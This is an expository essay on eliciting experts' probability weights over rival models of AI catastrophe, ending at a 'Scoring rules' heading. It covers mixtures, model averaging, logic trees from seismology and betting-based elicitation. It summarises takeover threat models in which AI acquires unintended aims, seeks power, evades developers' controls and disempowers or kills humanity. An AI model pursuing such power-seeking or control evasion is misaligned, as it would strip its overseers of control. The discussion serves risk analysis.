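# Eliciting coherent probability weights, and their precision, over rival models of AI risk

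## Why put weights on rival models of AI risk?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people who know a subject well. Analysts use it in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, usually because someone has to make a decision before the data are available. Advanced AI is such a case. Some researchers think it could lead to human extinction, others expect its effects to be more like those of the spread of electricity, and no catastrophe has yet happened that could show who is right.

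In a typical elicitation, experts agree on how something works but disagree about a quantity, such as how often a valve sticks. People who study AI risk disagree about how AI could cause harm, and they reason with rival risk models. Each risk model is an explicit account of how the harm could happen and yields a probability of that harm. One way to handle the disagreement is to ask an expert to divide a total belief of 1 among the risk models. Each model's share is its weight, and an analyst can use the weights to combine the models' probabilities into one.

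Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a risk model needs both scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that a model without scenarios misses large parts of the risk, and that it also needs estimates to support real trade-offs. Much of the public debate about AI has many scenarios but few estimates, as three well-known accounts show.

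### Three accounts that conflict

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most explicit of them while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry into six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
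2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage (he suggests more than $1 trillion in total).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
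6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplied these to estimate the probability that all six hold. His estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and said he offered numbers mainly because they make disagreement more productive than phrases like "significant risk".

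In November 2025, when he left for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date and did not derive the figure from the six premises, so it is not a new output of the 2021 chain, but it suggests that his concern has not eased. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues for "building the brakes", which means putting governments and companies in a position to slow AI development if the evidence of danger grows. He also warns that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage.

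The second account puts nearly all its emphasis on speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research itself, with each generation helping to build the next one faster. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier, which is how many times faster research progresses with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of ten, a year's worth of progress in methods takes a little over a month, and the people supervising it have only that long to notice a problem. In the scenario, the systems acquire aims that their developers did not intend. In one ending, the developers race on and the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the developers slow down and regain control. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since revised its dates more than once but kept the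 same feedback loop in its later forecasts.

Carlsmith gives this mechanism a smaller role. He says he is less focused than some writers on "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. He discusses it under premise 5 as one of several ways society could fail to correct its mistakes in time, and calls its plausibility "a very open question". The two accounts therefore overlap, but they differ on how much of the danger depends on a sudden acceleration.

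Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that the other two accounts share. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also from April 2025, separates what AI systems can do from how those abilities affect the world. A new method has its effects after people develop products from it, users adopt them, and firms, habits and laws slowly reorganise around them. This took decades with electricity, and they expect the same of AI. If they are right, there is time for accidents to happen on a small scale and for people to respond, and familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes keep working. They worry more about misuse, accidents and inequality than about a takeover, and they recommend policies that make society resilient under many possible futures. They give no probability of catastrophe, and have argued that estimates of extinction risk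 from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

Late in 2025 the two camps wrote down what they agreed on. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until a much more general and capable kind of system arrives, and both accept that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagree about whether such a system is coming soon, which is most of what a policymaker would like to know.

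By the standard of Touzet and colleagues, only Carlsmith's account is a complete risk model. The other two describe mechanisms but don't give a number, so an analyst who wants to weigh them has to supply the missing estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor advise against doing this for their account. An expert who attaches a percentage to "the AI 2027 view" or "the normal technology view" is therefore weighing a version that includes estimates someone else added.

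### Uncertainty inside a model and uncertainty about which model to use

Suppose an analyst accepts Carlsmith's six steps and is unsure only about their probabilities. The product is about 4.7% if every step has a probability of 0.6 (0.6⁶), and about 11.8% if every step has a probability of 0.7. (These figures are illustrative; Carlsmith did not give every step the same probability.) Raising each probability by 0.1 more than doubles the result, though a change that small would be hard to defend or attack at any single step. Uncertainty about the numbers inside a model is called parameter uncertainty.

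The usual remedy is to replace each single number with a spread of possible values. Take just two steps, each of which might have a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. If the two uncertainties are independent, the product is equally likely to be 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64. The average is 0.25, exactly what an analyst would get by multiplying the two averages of 0.5. The middle value is only 0.16. Now suppose that the two rise and fall together, because whatever makes one step likely also makes the other likely. The product is then either 0.04 or 0.64, and its average climbs to 0.34. The general rule is

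E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov, the covariance, measures how far x and y move together.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software. When its members widened the spread on all six of his steps, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. A reader who looked only at the median would conclude that knowing less about AI lowers the risk. The mean is the right figure for a decision that depends on the overall probability. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say they think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. They point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might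 be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

All of this takes Carlsmith's six steps as given. An expert could be very sure of every number in that chain and still suspect that progress will be too fast for anyone to correct anything, or so slow that the chain never starts. Wider error bars on premise 4 are a poor way to express either suspicion. The direction of the argument is also a choice. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe happens only if six things all happen, while other writers have it happen unless several things all go right. The two framings can give the same answer with single numbers, but with a spread on each number, the first lowers the median risk and the second raises it. MTAIR's members concluded that people should be uncertain about the framing itself.

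A range such as "5% to 10%" from a single model shows how much the output varies if the model's structure is right. Uncertainty about the structure needs to be quantified separately, by putting weights on rival models.

### The mixture formula and a worked example

Write H for the harm, M₁, M₂ and so on for the models, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights, which add up to 1. The overall probability is

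P(H) = w₁ × P(H | M₁) + w₂ × P(H | M₂) + …

Here P(H | M₁) is the probability of the harm if M₁ is the right model. The sum, called a mixture, is the law of total probability applied to models, and it holds when exactly one model on the list is right. This condition is strong because the accounts above overlap, the right one may be missing from the list, and calling a simplified model "right" could mean more than one thing. We assume for now that it holds.

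The three models in this table are loosely patterned on the three accounts, and each gives a probability for the same catastrophe by the same date. The outputs and weights are invented, not estimates from Carlsmith, *AI 2027*, or Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Model | Mechanism | Probability of catastrophe | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chain of steps to power-seeking AI | 10% | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
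| B | Rapid automation of AI research | 50% | 0.20 | 0.1000 |
| C | AI as a normal technology | 1% | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| Mixture | | | 1.00 | 0.1395 |

The mixture is just under 14%. Model B supplies 72% of that total despite having the smallest weight, while Model C supplies 3% despite having the largest. An analyst who adopted only the most credible model, C, would report a risk of 1%, about a fourteenth of the mixture. Using only the most credible model works well enough when the others make similar predictions, but not when one of them predicts a 50% chance of disaster.

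With the numbers in the table, checking whether an expert really gives B a weight of 0.20 is a better use of time than refining the estimate inside C. Moving 0.05 of weight from C to B raises the mixture by almost 2.5 percentage points, while moving it from C to A raises the mixture by less than half a point. Doubling model C's own output, from 1% to 2%, also adds less than half a point.

The weights are worth eliciting even if the overall probability is what matters, because very different views can produce the same total. Suppose a second expert gives A, B and C weights of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Her mixture is 0.080 + 0.060 + 0.0008, which is also about 14%. A survey that asked both experts only for an overall probability would show them agreeing.

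Suppose the two experts must choose between two policies. A brake on automated AI research would cut the risk under model B from 50% to 30% and do nothing under A or C. Stricter tests before deployment would cut the risk under A from 10% to 4% and do nothing under B or C. For the first expert, the brake removes 4 percentage points of risk (0.20 × 20) and the tests remove 2.1 (0.35 × 6). For the second, the brake removes 2.4 points and the tests remove 4.8. The experts agree on the total risk, but the first should vote for the brake and the second for the tests, because they put different weights on the models, which the total doesn't show.

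This argument has a limit, because nobody needs the weights to choose a policy that does best under every model. Jackson and colleagues similarly observe that two risk models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the available measures in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more to a decision than accuracy does. An analyst should check for such agreement first. The weights become useful when the models rank the measures differently, as they do here.

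### Where could the weights come from?

Statisticians have a standard method for averaging over models, called Bayesian model averaging. It starts with a weight for each model, set before seeing the evidence, multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the models that gave the evidence a higher probability. The final forecast is the mixture formula with these updated weights.

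The method is one of the suggestions in a paper by Jackson and colleagues, which appeared in September 2026 and draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper covers only part of AI risk, namely misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some of the problem of losing control of AI systems. A consensus was emerging among the participants that the field should expect many models to coexist, and that this is a strength. One reason is that judging whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold requires a different model from comparing safeguards. Another is that nobody knows which structural assumptions are right, so it makes sense to run several models side by side. People can then be more confident in results the models agree on, and use the disagreements to see which assumptions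 matter most. The paper cites climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting as fields where model averaging already works, but leaves open how AI risk models should be combined.

AI risk models are harder to test than weather models. A weather model is tested every day, and after a season its weight depends very little on anyone's opinion. As Jackson and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the near-misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. If A, B and C all gave the same probability to everything observed so far, each weight would be multiplied by the same number, and rescaling would return the analyst to her starting weights. Real evidence on AI is slightly more informative than this, because the models disagree about some things that will be visible well before any catastrophe. For now, though,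 most of each weight has to come from judgement. An analyst can use model averaging once she has starting weights, but it gives her no method for choosing them.

Earlier work has mostly used expert judgement to estimate quantities within a model whose structure is already chosen, rather than to weigh rival models. In the cyber-risk models that Jackson and colleagues review, for example, experts estimate inputs such as the chance that an attacker completes a given step. The modellers then fit a probability distribution to the answers and run simulations to carry the uncertainty through to a figure for annual damage.

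MTAIR came closer to weighing models against each other. Its members wanted to treat conflicting accounts of AI risk like competing experts, and their software let a user decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's chain relative to "outside view" considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The outside view had a fixed score of 1, so a user who gave the chain a score of 3 was in effect choosing weights of 0.75 for the chain and 0.25 for the outside view. But the project had built only one detailed model, so there was no full rival to weigh it against. Users set the score by moving a slider, and nothing in the procedure tested whether the score was a considered judgement or whether the same person would choose it again the following week.

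The project's members were also wary of asking for numbers too early, since two people can give different dates for "human-level AI" simply because they mean different things by it. So they designed an exercise in which an expert sorts cards with terms from the AI safety debate into groups and explains the grouping aloud, and they tried it among themselves before taking it to outsiders. Differences in meaning are an even greater concern with whole models. Two experts who each give model B a weight of 0.20 have agreed on very little if one of them pictures research speeding up threefold and the other a hundredfold.

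A literature search found no published exercise that elicited weights over whole AI risk models through bets or bet-like choices, though it could easily have missed unpublished work or work under another name. The gap is slightly surprising because the literature already discusses bets. Carlsmith remarks that people who try to influence the future often express "bets" about it through their actions, whether or not they have made a forecast. For example, a foundation that spends its whole budget on slowing automated AI research has put considerable weight on something like model B, even if no one there has written down a number. Carlsmith also concedes that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market to settle. Anyone who wants to replace the slider with a bet would first have to deal with that loose wording, and then with the problem that someone who wins a bet on catastrophe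 is unlikely to be able to collect.

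## What is a model's weight the probability of?

A bet needs an event that decides who wins. An expert who gives a weight of 0.20 to model B, in which AI rapidly automates AI research, seems to be stating a probability. People who weight rival models have given three conflicting answers about what such a weight is the probability of.

The most natural reading, the truth reading, is that 0.20 is the probability that B is true, meaning that B correctly describes how AI could cause a catastrophe. On the outperformance reading, 0.20 is B's outperformance probability, the probability that its forecast will be closer to the outcome than any rival's on the list. On the merit reading, 0.20 is a grade for quality, rescaled so that all the grades add up to 1, and is not the probability of any event. An expert who marks A, B and C at 7, 4 and 9 out of ten gives them weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, the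 same as in the worked example, without ever thinking about a probability. The scores on MTAIR's slider became weights in this way.

Nobody can tell from a table of weights which reading the expert had in mind. The difference matters once an analyst puts the weights into the mixture formula, because the formula is a theorem about probabilities.

### Is the true model on the list?

The problem with the truth reading is that hardly anyone believes a simple model is literally true. In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases, and Yao (2019) works out what the weights can mean in each in *Bayesian Aggregation*.

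In the "M-closed" case (M is the list of models), one of the listed models generated the data, but the analyst doesn't know which. The truth reading works here and also gives good forecasts. Yao shows that the weights that maximise the expected logarithmic score, a measure of accuracy based on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, are exactly the probabilities that each model is true. But he thinks the case is rare outside computer simulations, where somebody wrote the true model.

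In the "M-complete" case, the analyst can describe a model that expresses her full beliefs, but it is not on the list, perhaps because it takes too long to run or is too hard to explain. A climate scientist might weight three simple models for a briefing while trusting a much larger one. Each simple model then has no chance of being true. Outperformance probabilities still make sense, and she could calculate them by running the large model many times and counting how often each simple one comes closest. But she would have little reason to, since if the large model is usable, she can forecast with it directly.

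In the "M-open" case, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down, because the problem is too hard or they lack the time or expertise. AI risk surely belongs here. Truth weights, taken literally, would then be 0 for each of A, B and C, which makes them useless in a mixture. Outperformance probabilities still make sense, because an expert can have beliefs about which forecast will come closest without knowing the process that produces the outcome. Merit grades can be used in all three cases, but only because they cannot turn out to be wrong.

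For M-open problems Yao recommends stacking, which picks the weights whose blend of models best predicts past observations, when each observation is predicted by models fitted without it. The weights are chosen only to make the blend accurate, so they are not the probability of anything. Stacking typically forecasts better than Bayesian model averaging, which in the M-open case tends to put all the weight on the closest model as data accumulate, even if another is almost as close. But stacking needs a record of outcomes, and there is none for AI catastrophes. An expert's outperformance probabilities seem the obvious substitute.

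### Bunn's proposal and French's objection

Derek Bunn developed the outperformance reading in the 1970s. He addressed the problem of combining forecasts in *Bayesian approach to the linear synthesis of forecasts* (Bunn, 1975). He then compared his method with choosing weights that minimize the variance of the forecast errors in *Comparative evaluation of the outperformance and minimum variance procedures* (Bunn, 1977).

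Bessler and Chamberlain (1986), in *On Bayesian Composite Forecasting*, explain why Bunn avoided weighting models by their truth. He held that weights for "truthfulness" lead to several problems, one of which is that nobody can ever confirm or refute a model that generalises from data. Anyone can look up, however, which of two forecasts came closer. The model that forecasts better may also not be the truer one. An economist may expect a simple extrapolation of past prices to forecast better than a detailed model of supply and demand, and still think that the detailed model describes the market better.

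Bessler and Chamberlain tried the idea on hog prices. The universities of Missouri and Purdue had each published forecasts of American hog prices one quarter ahead, and three agricultural economists who knew both groups stated how likely Purdue's forecast was to be the closer one in any given number of quarters. The economists earned small sums, which a scoring rule calculated from their answers and the results. Two favoured Purdue and one favoured Missouri. Over the 36 quarters from 1976 to 1984, Missouri came closer 19 times and Purdue 16 times, with one tie, and the weights from the economist who had favoured Missouri gave the most accurate combined forecast. No comparable exercise could have paid the economists for stating the probability that Missouri's forecasters had the true theory of hog prices.

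The decision theorist Simon French accepted that an outperformance probability can be checked, but objected that using it as a weight leaves the mixture formula unjustified. The formula requires each weight to be the probability of the condition under which the model's output applies. B's output of 50% is a probability of catastrophe only given that the world is as B describes it, which is a different event from B forecasting best.

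Models A, B and C, with their outputs of 10%, 50% and 1%, show how much the switch can distort the weights. Suppose the models are judged by how close their outputs are to the actual outcome, counted as 100% if the catastrophe happens and 0% if it doesn't. B is closest if it happens and C is closest if it doesn't, so B's outperformance probability is the probability of catastrophe and C's is the probability of no catastrophe. A is never closest, so its outperformance probability is 0 even for an expert who finds it by far the most convincing.

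Take the expert from the worked example, whose overall probability is about 14%. Her outperformance probabilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.14 and 0.86, and the mixture formula turns them into

0 × 10% + 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 1% ≈ 8%.

She believes the probability of catastrophe is 14%, but the formula gives 8%. The law of total probability still applies, because exactly one of the three models will come closest. It requires the probability of catastrophe given that each model comes closest, which here is 100% for B and 0% for C. With those numbers the sum is 14% again, but the calculation no longer uses the models' own outputs, and the expert had to know her answer before she could start.

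Bunn would probably have said that outperformance should be judged over a run of forecasts. That does give A a chance to win, because a middling forecast is often the closest when the outcome is a quantity such as the speed of AI research. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a model can be right about the speed of research and wrong about what that speed leads to. If the expert learned that B had beaten its rivals on twenty questions about the speed of research, she would probably raise her probability of catastrophe, perhaps to 30%, but she wouldn't have to raise it to 50%.

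A search found no direct reply from Bunn. But Bunn (1981), in *Two Methodologies for the Linear Combination of Forecasts*, compares weights that minimise error with weights that are probabilities of models, and tries to identify the practical circumstances that suit each. This suggests he thought the choice depended on the purpose. Someone who wants an accurate forecast of next quarter's hog prices has a track record and can judge the weights by their results, whatever the weights mean. The case for a mixture over A, B and C rests entirely on the probability rules, so French's objection is much stronger there.

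### What "true" could mean

French defended "true" as a workable notion. One way to make it workable is to replace "B is true" with a condition about the world, such as "by the end of 2035, AI systems have made AI research at least ten times faster for a full year". B's weight is then the probability of that condition, and B's output is the probability of catastrophe if the condition holds, so nobody has to believe that B is right in every detail.

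The mixture gives the expert's own probability of catastrophe if exactly one of the listed conditions holds and she would adopt a model's output as her own probability on learning that its condition holds. The second requirement fails if, for example, she gives the tenfold speedup a probability of 0.20 but thinks it would bring a 30% risk rather than the figure its model outputs. The formula should then use 30%, which lowers the mixture from 14% to 10%. An elicitor therefore has to ask about the output as well as the weight.

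This doesn't work equally well for all three models. B differs from the others mostly in what it predicts about the speed of research, which an observer could measure. C and A differ partly in what they predict for the same circumstances. Both are compatible with companies deploying capable AI agents widely, but C implies that audits and fail-safes keep working, while A implies that they may not. A condition that separates them therefore has to mention the safeguards, for example "no AI system evades its developers' controls for more than a month". Writing such conditions takes effort, and an expert may complain that they leave out what she finds most important about a model, but without them she would be giving the probability of something nobody has defined.

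### The dispute over logic trees

Earthquake analysts have argued about this question for about two decades. They estimate how often the shaking at a site, such as a planned power station, will exceed a given strength. Historical records often cover only a few centuries, while a full test of the models would take thousands of years of data, so several models remain candidates. Analysts arrange them in a logic tree. Each fork is an open question, each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. One fork usually holds rival ground-motion models, which predict how hard the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size.

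The mixture formula requires that the branches of a logic tree exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) doubted that real logic trees meet this requirement. The rival ground-motion models are simplified equations, often fitted to similar data, and nobody thinks exactly one of them is true.

Some analysts responded by treating the weights as quality grades. Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn argued against this in a 2011 paper subtitled "Summing up to one is not enough". Grades divided by their total add up to one, but they still aren't the probabilities of any event. The results then depend on arbitrary grading choices. If the expert who marked A, B and C at 7, 4 and 9 had given each one point more, the mixture would have risen from 14.0% to 14.8%, though her opinion of the models was the same. The problem is worse when there are many models. If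 twenty models are graded between 5 and 10, none can get a weight above about 0.1, however strongly the expert prefers it, and the mixture ends up close to a plain average.

Scherbaum and Kuehn wanted a weight to be a degree of belief that a model is "the one that should be used". In *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*, Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen (2011) built bets on that phrase by asking the expert to imagine that someone will reveal tomorrow which model should be used. The phrase is convenient because it doesn't assume that any model is true, but it doesn't specify what makes a model the right one to use. The mixture formula holds if the phrase means that the expert would adopt the model's number as her own, but it lacks that justification if the phrase means only that the model is the least bad on the list.

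In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) argues that models are never true but some are better than others, and that a weight is the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Exactly one branch must be the best, so the weights obey the rules of probability. This answers Bommer and Scherbaum, but it is open to French's objection. Suppose that there is a true risk and that the best model is the one closest to it. A, at 10%, is then the best of the three for any true risk between 5.5% and 30%, and B is the best for anything above 30%. An expert who learned that A is best would know only that the risk is between 5.5% and 30%, not that it is 10%. If she thought all values within each model's range equally likely, the average risks for A, B and C would be about 18%, 65% and 3%. With the same weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45,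 her overall probability would be about 20% instead of 14%.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva reject the probability reading for a different reason in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*. In their example, two boys have biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy and then one of his coins at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time, which is the weighted average. If the person tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. Marzocchi and his colleagues think earthquake hazard resembles the single unknown coin, so the weighted average is not the true hazard. They would treat the branches as a sample of reasonable opinions and report the whole spread, and they accept that the weights then lose their specific probabilistic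 meaning.

This argument is weaker for AI catastrophe, because humanity can be permanently disempowered only once. For a single toss of an unknown coin, 54% is still the right probability of heads. The spread across models is worth reporting anyway, since it shows how much we could gain by finding out which model is right.

The choice of reading also changes the weights when there is plenty of data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Hierarchical Ground-Motion Models*, Mak, Clements and Schorlemmer (2017) computed weights for four ground-motion models from the same earthquake records in three ways. The first rescales each model's average score, so the weight is a merit grade. The second gives the Bayesian probability that each model is the true one, starting from equal weights. The third, which they proposed, redraws the records at random 300 times and counts how often each model scores best, so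 the weight measures a form of outperformance.

| Ground-motion model | Rescaled score | Bayesian weight | Frequency of scoring best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou and Youngs | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Abrahamson and Silva | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Boore and Atkinson | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Campbell and Bozorgnia | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An analyst who used the rescaled scores would treat the four models as nearly interchangeable, though three of them get almost no weight in the other two columns. Even a weight of 0.94 doesn't show that the winning model is much better. Mak and colleagues compare such a model to a train identical to its rivals except that its ticket always costs ten cents less, so it wins every comparison by very little.

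They also construct a case in which three models, X, Y and Z, are scored over ten rounds and the pairwise results form a cycle. X beats Y in seven rounds, Y beats Z in seven, and Z beats X in six. X scores best overall in four rounds and the others in three each, so X gets the largest weight even though it loses to Z in most rounds. An elicitor who asks about outperformance therefore has to say whether a model must beat one rival or all of them at once.

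The dispute is still open. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, the manual for a widely used hazard program, allows a branch's number to be either a degree of confidence or a probability. The program performs the same calculation in both cases.

### Overlapping models and near-duplicates

Earthquake analysts at least have equations to compare, but even they can find it hard to tell whether two models overlap, as Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) point out in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*. A long list of models, they add, covers more than a short list of very different ones but is more likely to count the same idea twice.

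AI risk models overlap. Carlsmith's chain allows for AI that improves AI, so a future in which automated research leads to power-seeking AI fits both A and B. C overlaps with them partly because AI could behave like a normal technology for ten years and then stop doing so.

Suppose that A includes a one-in-ten chance of runaway research automation, which brings a 50% risk, and that the risk is about 5.6% otherwise. A's output is then 10%, half of which comes from the futures that A shares with B. If the expert counted the shared futures under A when she set her weights, the mixture of 14% is correct. If she counted them under B, then A should cover only the futures without runaway automation, its output should be 5.6%, and the mixture is 12.4%. Her weights are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 either way, so the analyst has to ask her where she counted the shared futures. Defining A's condition beforehand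 to exclude the speedup that defines B, and then re-estimating A's output, is safer.

In *Capturing geographically varying uncertainty earthquake ground motion models*, John Douglas avoids the problem by scaling one "backbone" model up and down. He considers this more defensible than filling a logic tree with whatever models others have published. The scaled versions differ in a known way, so none duplicates another by accident. It is hard to see how this would work for A, B and C, which disagree about the mechanism as well as the size of the risk.

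Near-duplicates are an extreme form of overlap, and they are likely because people tend to publish variations on popular accounts. Suppose another group publishes B′, which has the same mechanism as B and the same output of 50%, so nobody learns anything new about AI. An expert who grades models on merit gives B′ a 4, the same grade she gave B, and after rescaling, the mixture rises from 14% to 20%. Giving every model equal weight, a common default, has the same flaw. Adding B′ then raises the mixture from 20% to 28%.

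On the truth reading, or with explicit conditions, B and B′ describe the same futures and must share the original 0.20, so the mixture stays at 14%. But the expert has to notice that they are duplicates. Bayesian model averaging doesn't correct for duplicates if she starts with equal weights, and Yao warns that it often performs disastrously when the list has many similar weak models. He singles out stacking as immune to duplicates, since a blend of forecasts stays the same however two identical forecasts split their joint weight.

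Outperformance probabilities can change in stranger ways. If B′ put the risk at 51% instead of 50%, it would be closer than B whenever a catastrophe happened, and B's outperformance probability would fall from 0.14 to 0 because of a one-point difference that no one could defend. An elicitor can avoid most of this by first asking the expert for the total weight of the models that share a mechanism, then asking how to divide it among them.

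## How does a bet turn a judgement into a number?

Asking an expert directly how likely she thinks model B's condition is, a tenfold speedup of AI research by the end of 2035, can give an unreliable weight for B. People use percentages loosely, and an expert who has argued for B in public may give the figure that suits her reputation. A bet makes the question more definite, because a probability of 0.20 commits her to some choices and not others, and she can lose by stating a probability she doesn't believe. We assume for now that a referee will settle every bet promptly and pay the winner, although this is far from true of bets on an AI catastrophe.

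### De Finetti's betting price

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability as the price at which she would bet. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if B's condition comes true and nothing otherwise. The expert names a single price, and the elicitor then decides whether the expert must buy or sell the ticket at that price. Her price divided by $100 is her probability.

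Suppose her probability is 0.20, so the ticket is worth $20 to her on average. If she names $30, the elicitor can make her buy at that price, and she loses $10 on average. If she names $12, the elicitor can make her sell at that price, and she loses $8 on average. Only a price of $20 avoids both losses. Her prices for several tickets must also be consistent with one another, or an opponent could combine trades at those prices to guarantee her a loss.

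The method's weakness is that she has an opponent. If she is certain the elicitor doubts B and will make her buy, she should name a price well below $20 to get the ticket cheaply. If she suspects the elicitor knows more than she does, she can expect to be on the wrong side of the trade whatever price she names. She may also dislike risk, in which case the highest price she would pay for the ticket is below the lowest she would sell it for, and no single price describes her attitude.

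### The reference lottery

The reference lottery replaces the opponent with an urn. The elicitor offers the expert a choice between two ways of winning the same $100. She can have the ticket on B's condition, or she can draw a ball from an urn of 100 balls and win if it is red. The elicitor then changes the number of red balls until she finds the choice difficult:

1. With 50 red balls she takes the urn, so her probability is below 0.50.
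2. With 10 red balls she takes the ticket, so it is above 0.10.
3. With 30 she takes the urn, and with 15 she takes the ticket.
4. With 20 she doesn't mind which she gets, so her probability is 0.20.

If each urn splits the remaining range in half, seven choices are enough to find her probability to the nearest percentage point.

The method works even if the elicitor knows nothing about her attitude to money. Let u($100) be the value she puts on winning and u($0) the value she puts on winning nothing. With r as the urn's chance of a win and p as her probability, indifference means that

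p × u($100) + (1 − p) × u($0) = r × u($100) + (1 − r) × u($0),

which is true only if p = r. The prize is the same on both sides, so its value cancels out. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, uses this indifference as the definition of a belief. The definition requires the balance point to stay the same when the prize changes, so an expert who settles on 20 balls for $100 should also settle on 20 for $10.

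Some experts prefer the urn because its odds are known. Such an expert might value the ticket on B's condition the same as a bet on drawing red from an urn with only 15 red balls, and the opposite ticket, which pays if the condition fails, the same as a bet on an urn with 75. The two numbers should add up to 100 but add up to 90, so asking about both tickets reveals the problem.

If the elicitor pays out on one of these choices, picked at random, an expert who understands the procedure can gain by answering falsely. She can pretend to prefer the ticket to an urn with 50 red balls, so that the next urn has more. To prevent this, the elicitor must set the offers before she answers.

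### Random prices

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a way to get people to state truthfully how much they value ordinary goods. The owner of a mug, for example, states the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the mug. Her stated price affects whether she sells but not the price she receives, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

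The version for probabilities replaces the mug with the ticket and the random price with a random chance of winning. The expert reports a number q, and a computer draws a number r between 0 and 1. If r is above q, she gets a lottery with chance r of winning the prize. Otherwise she gets the ticket. Experimenters often present this as a list of 100 choices and pay out on one row, picked at random. These are some of the rows for an expert who believes 0.20:

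| Row | Option 1 | Option 2 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 if B's condition holds | $100 with a 10% chance | Option 1 |
| 19 | $100 if B's condition holds | $100 with a 19% chance | Option 1 |
| 21 | $100 if B's condition holds | $100 with a 21% chance | Option 2 |
| 50 | $100 if B's condition holds | $100 with a 50% chance | Option 2 |

She only has to report the row at which she switches, because it determines her choice in all the others. If she reports 0.30 instead of 0.20, she gets the ticket in rows 21 to 30, where she would rather have had the lottery. This lowers her chance of winning in those rows by about 5 percentage points on average. The computer picks one of them a tenth of the time, so exaggerating lowers her overall chance by about half a percentage point. If her probability is p and she reports q, her total chance of winning is pq + (1 − q²)/2. The slope with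 respect to q is p − q, so her chance is highest when q = p.

Healy's *Explaining the BDM* points out that mechanisms of this kind reward honesty even from people who aren't risk-neutral, as long as they never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another on offer.

The economist Edi Karni described two forms of the mechanism in 2009. In the "declarative" form, the participant states her number before the draw, as above. In the "clock" form, she holds the ticket while the chance of winning the lottery climbs from zero, and she quits when she would rather have the lottery. A computer also quits, at a random point that she can't see. If she quits first, she gets the lottery with the computer's number as her chance of winning, and if the computer quits first, she keeps the ticket. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that the clock was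 more accurate when enough participants were naive about the mechanism. One reason was that participants were more likely to act in their own interest when they only had to decide whether to quit yet. The other was that the clock often stopped before a naive participant gave a bad answer. Stopping early is a drawback when there are only a few experts, because whenever the computer quits first, the elicitor learns only that the expert's number is higher than the computer's.

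### Scoring rules

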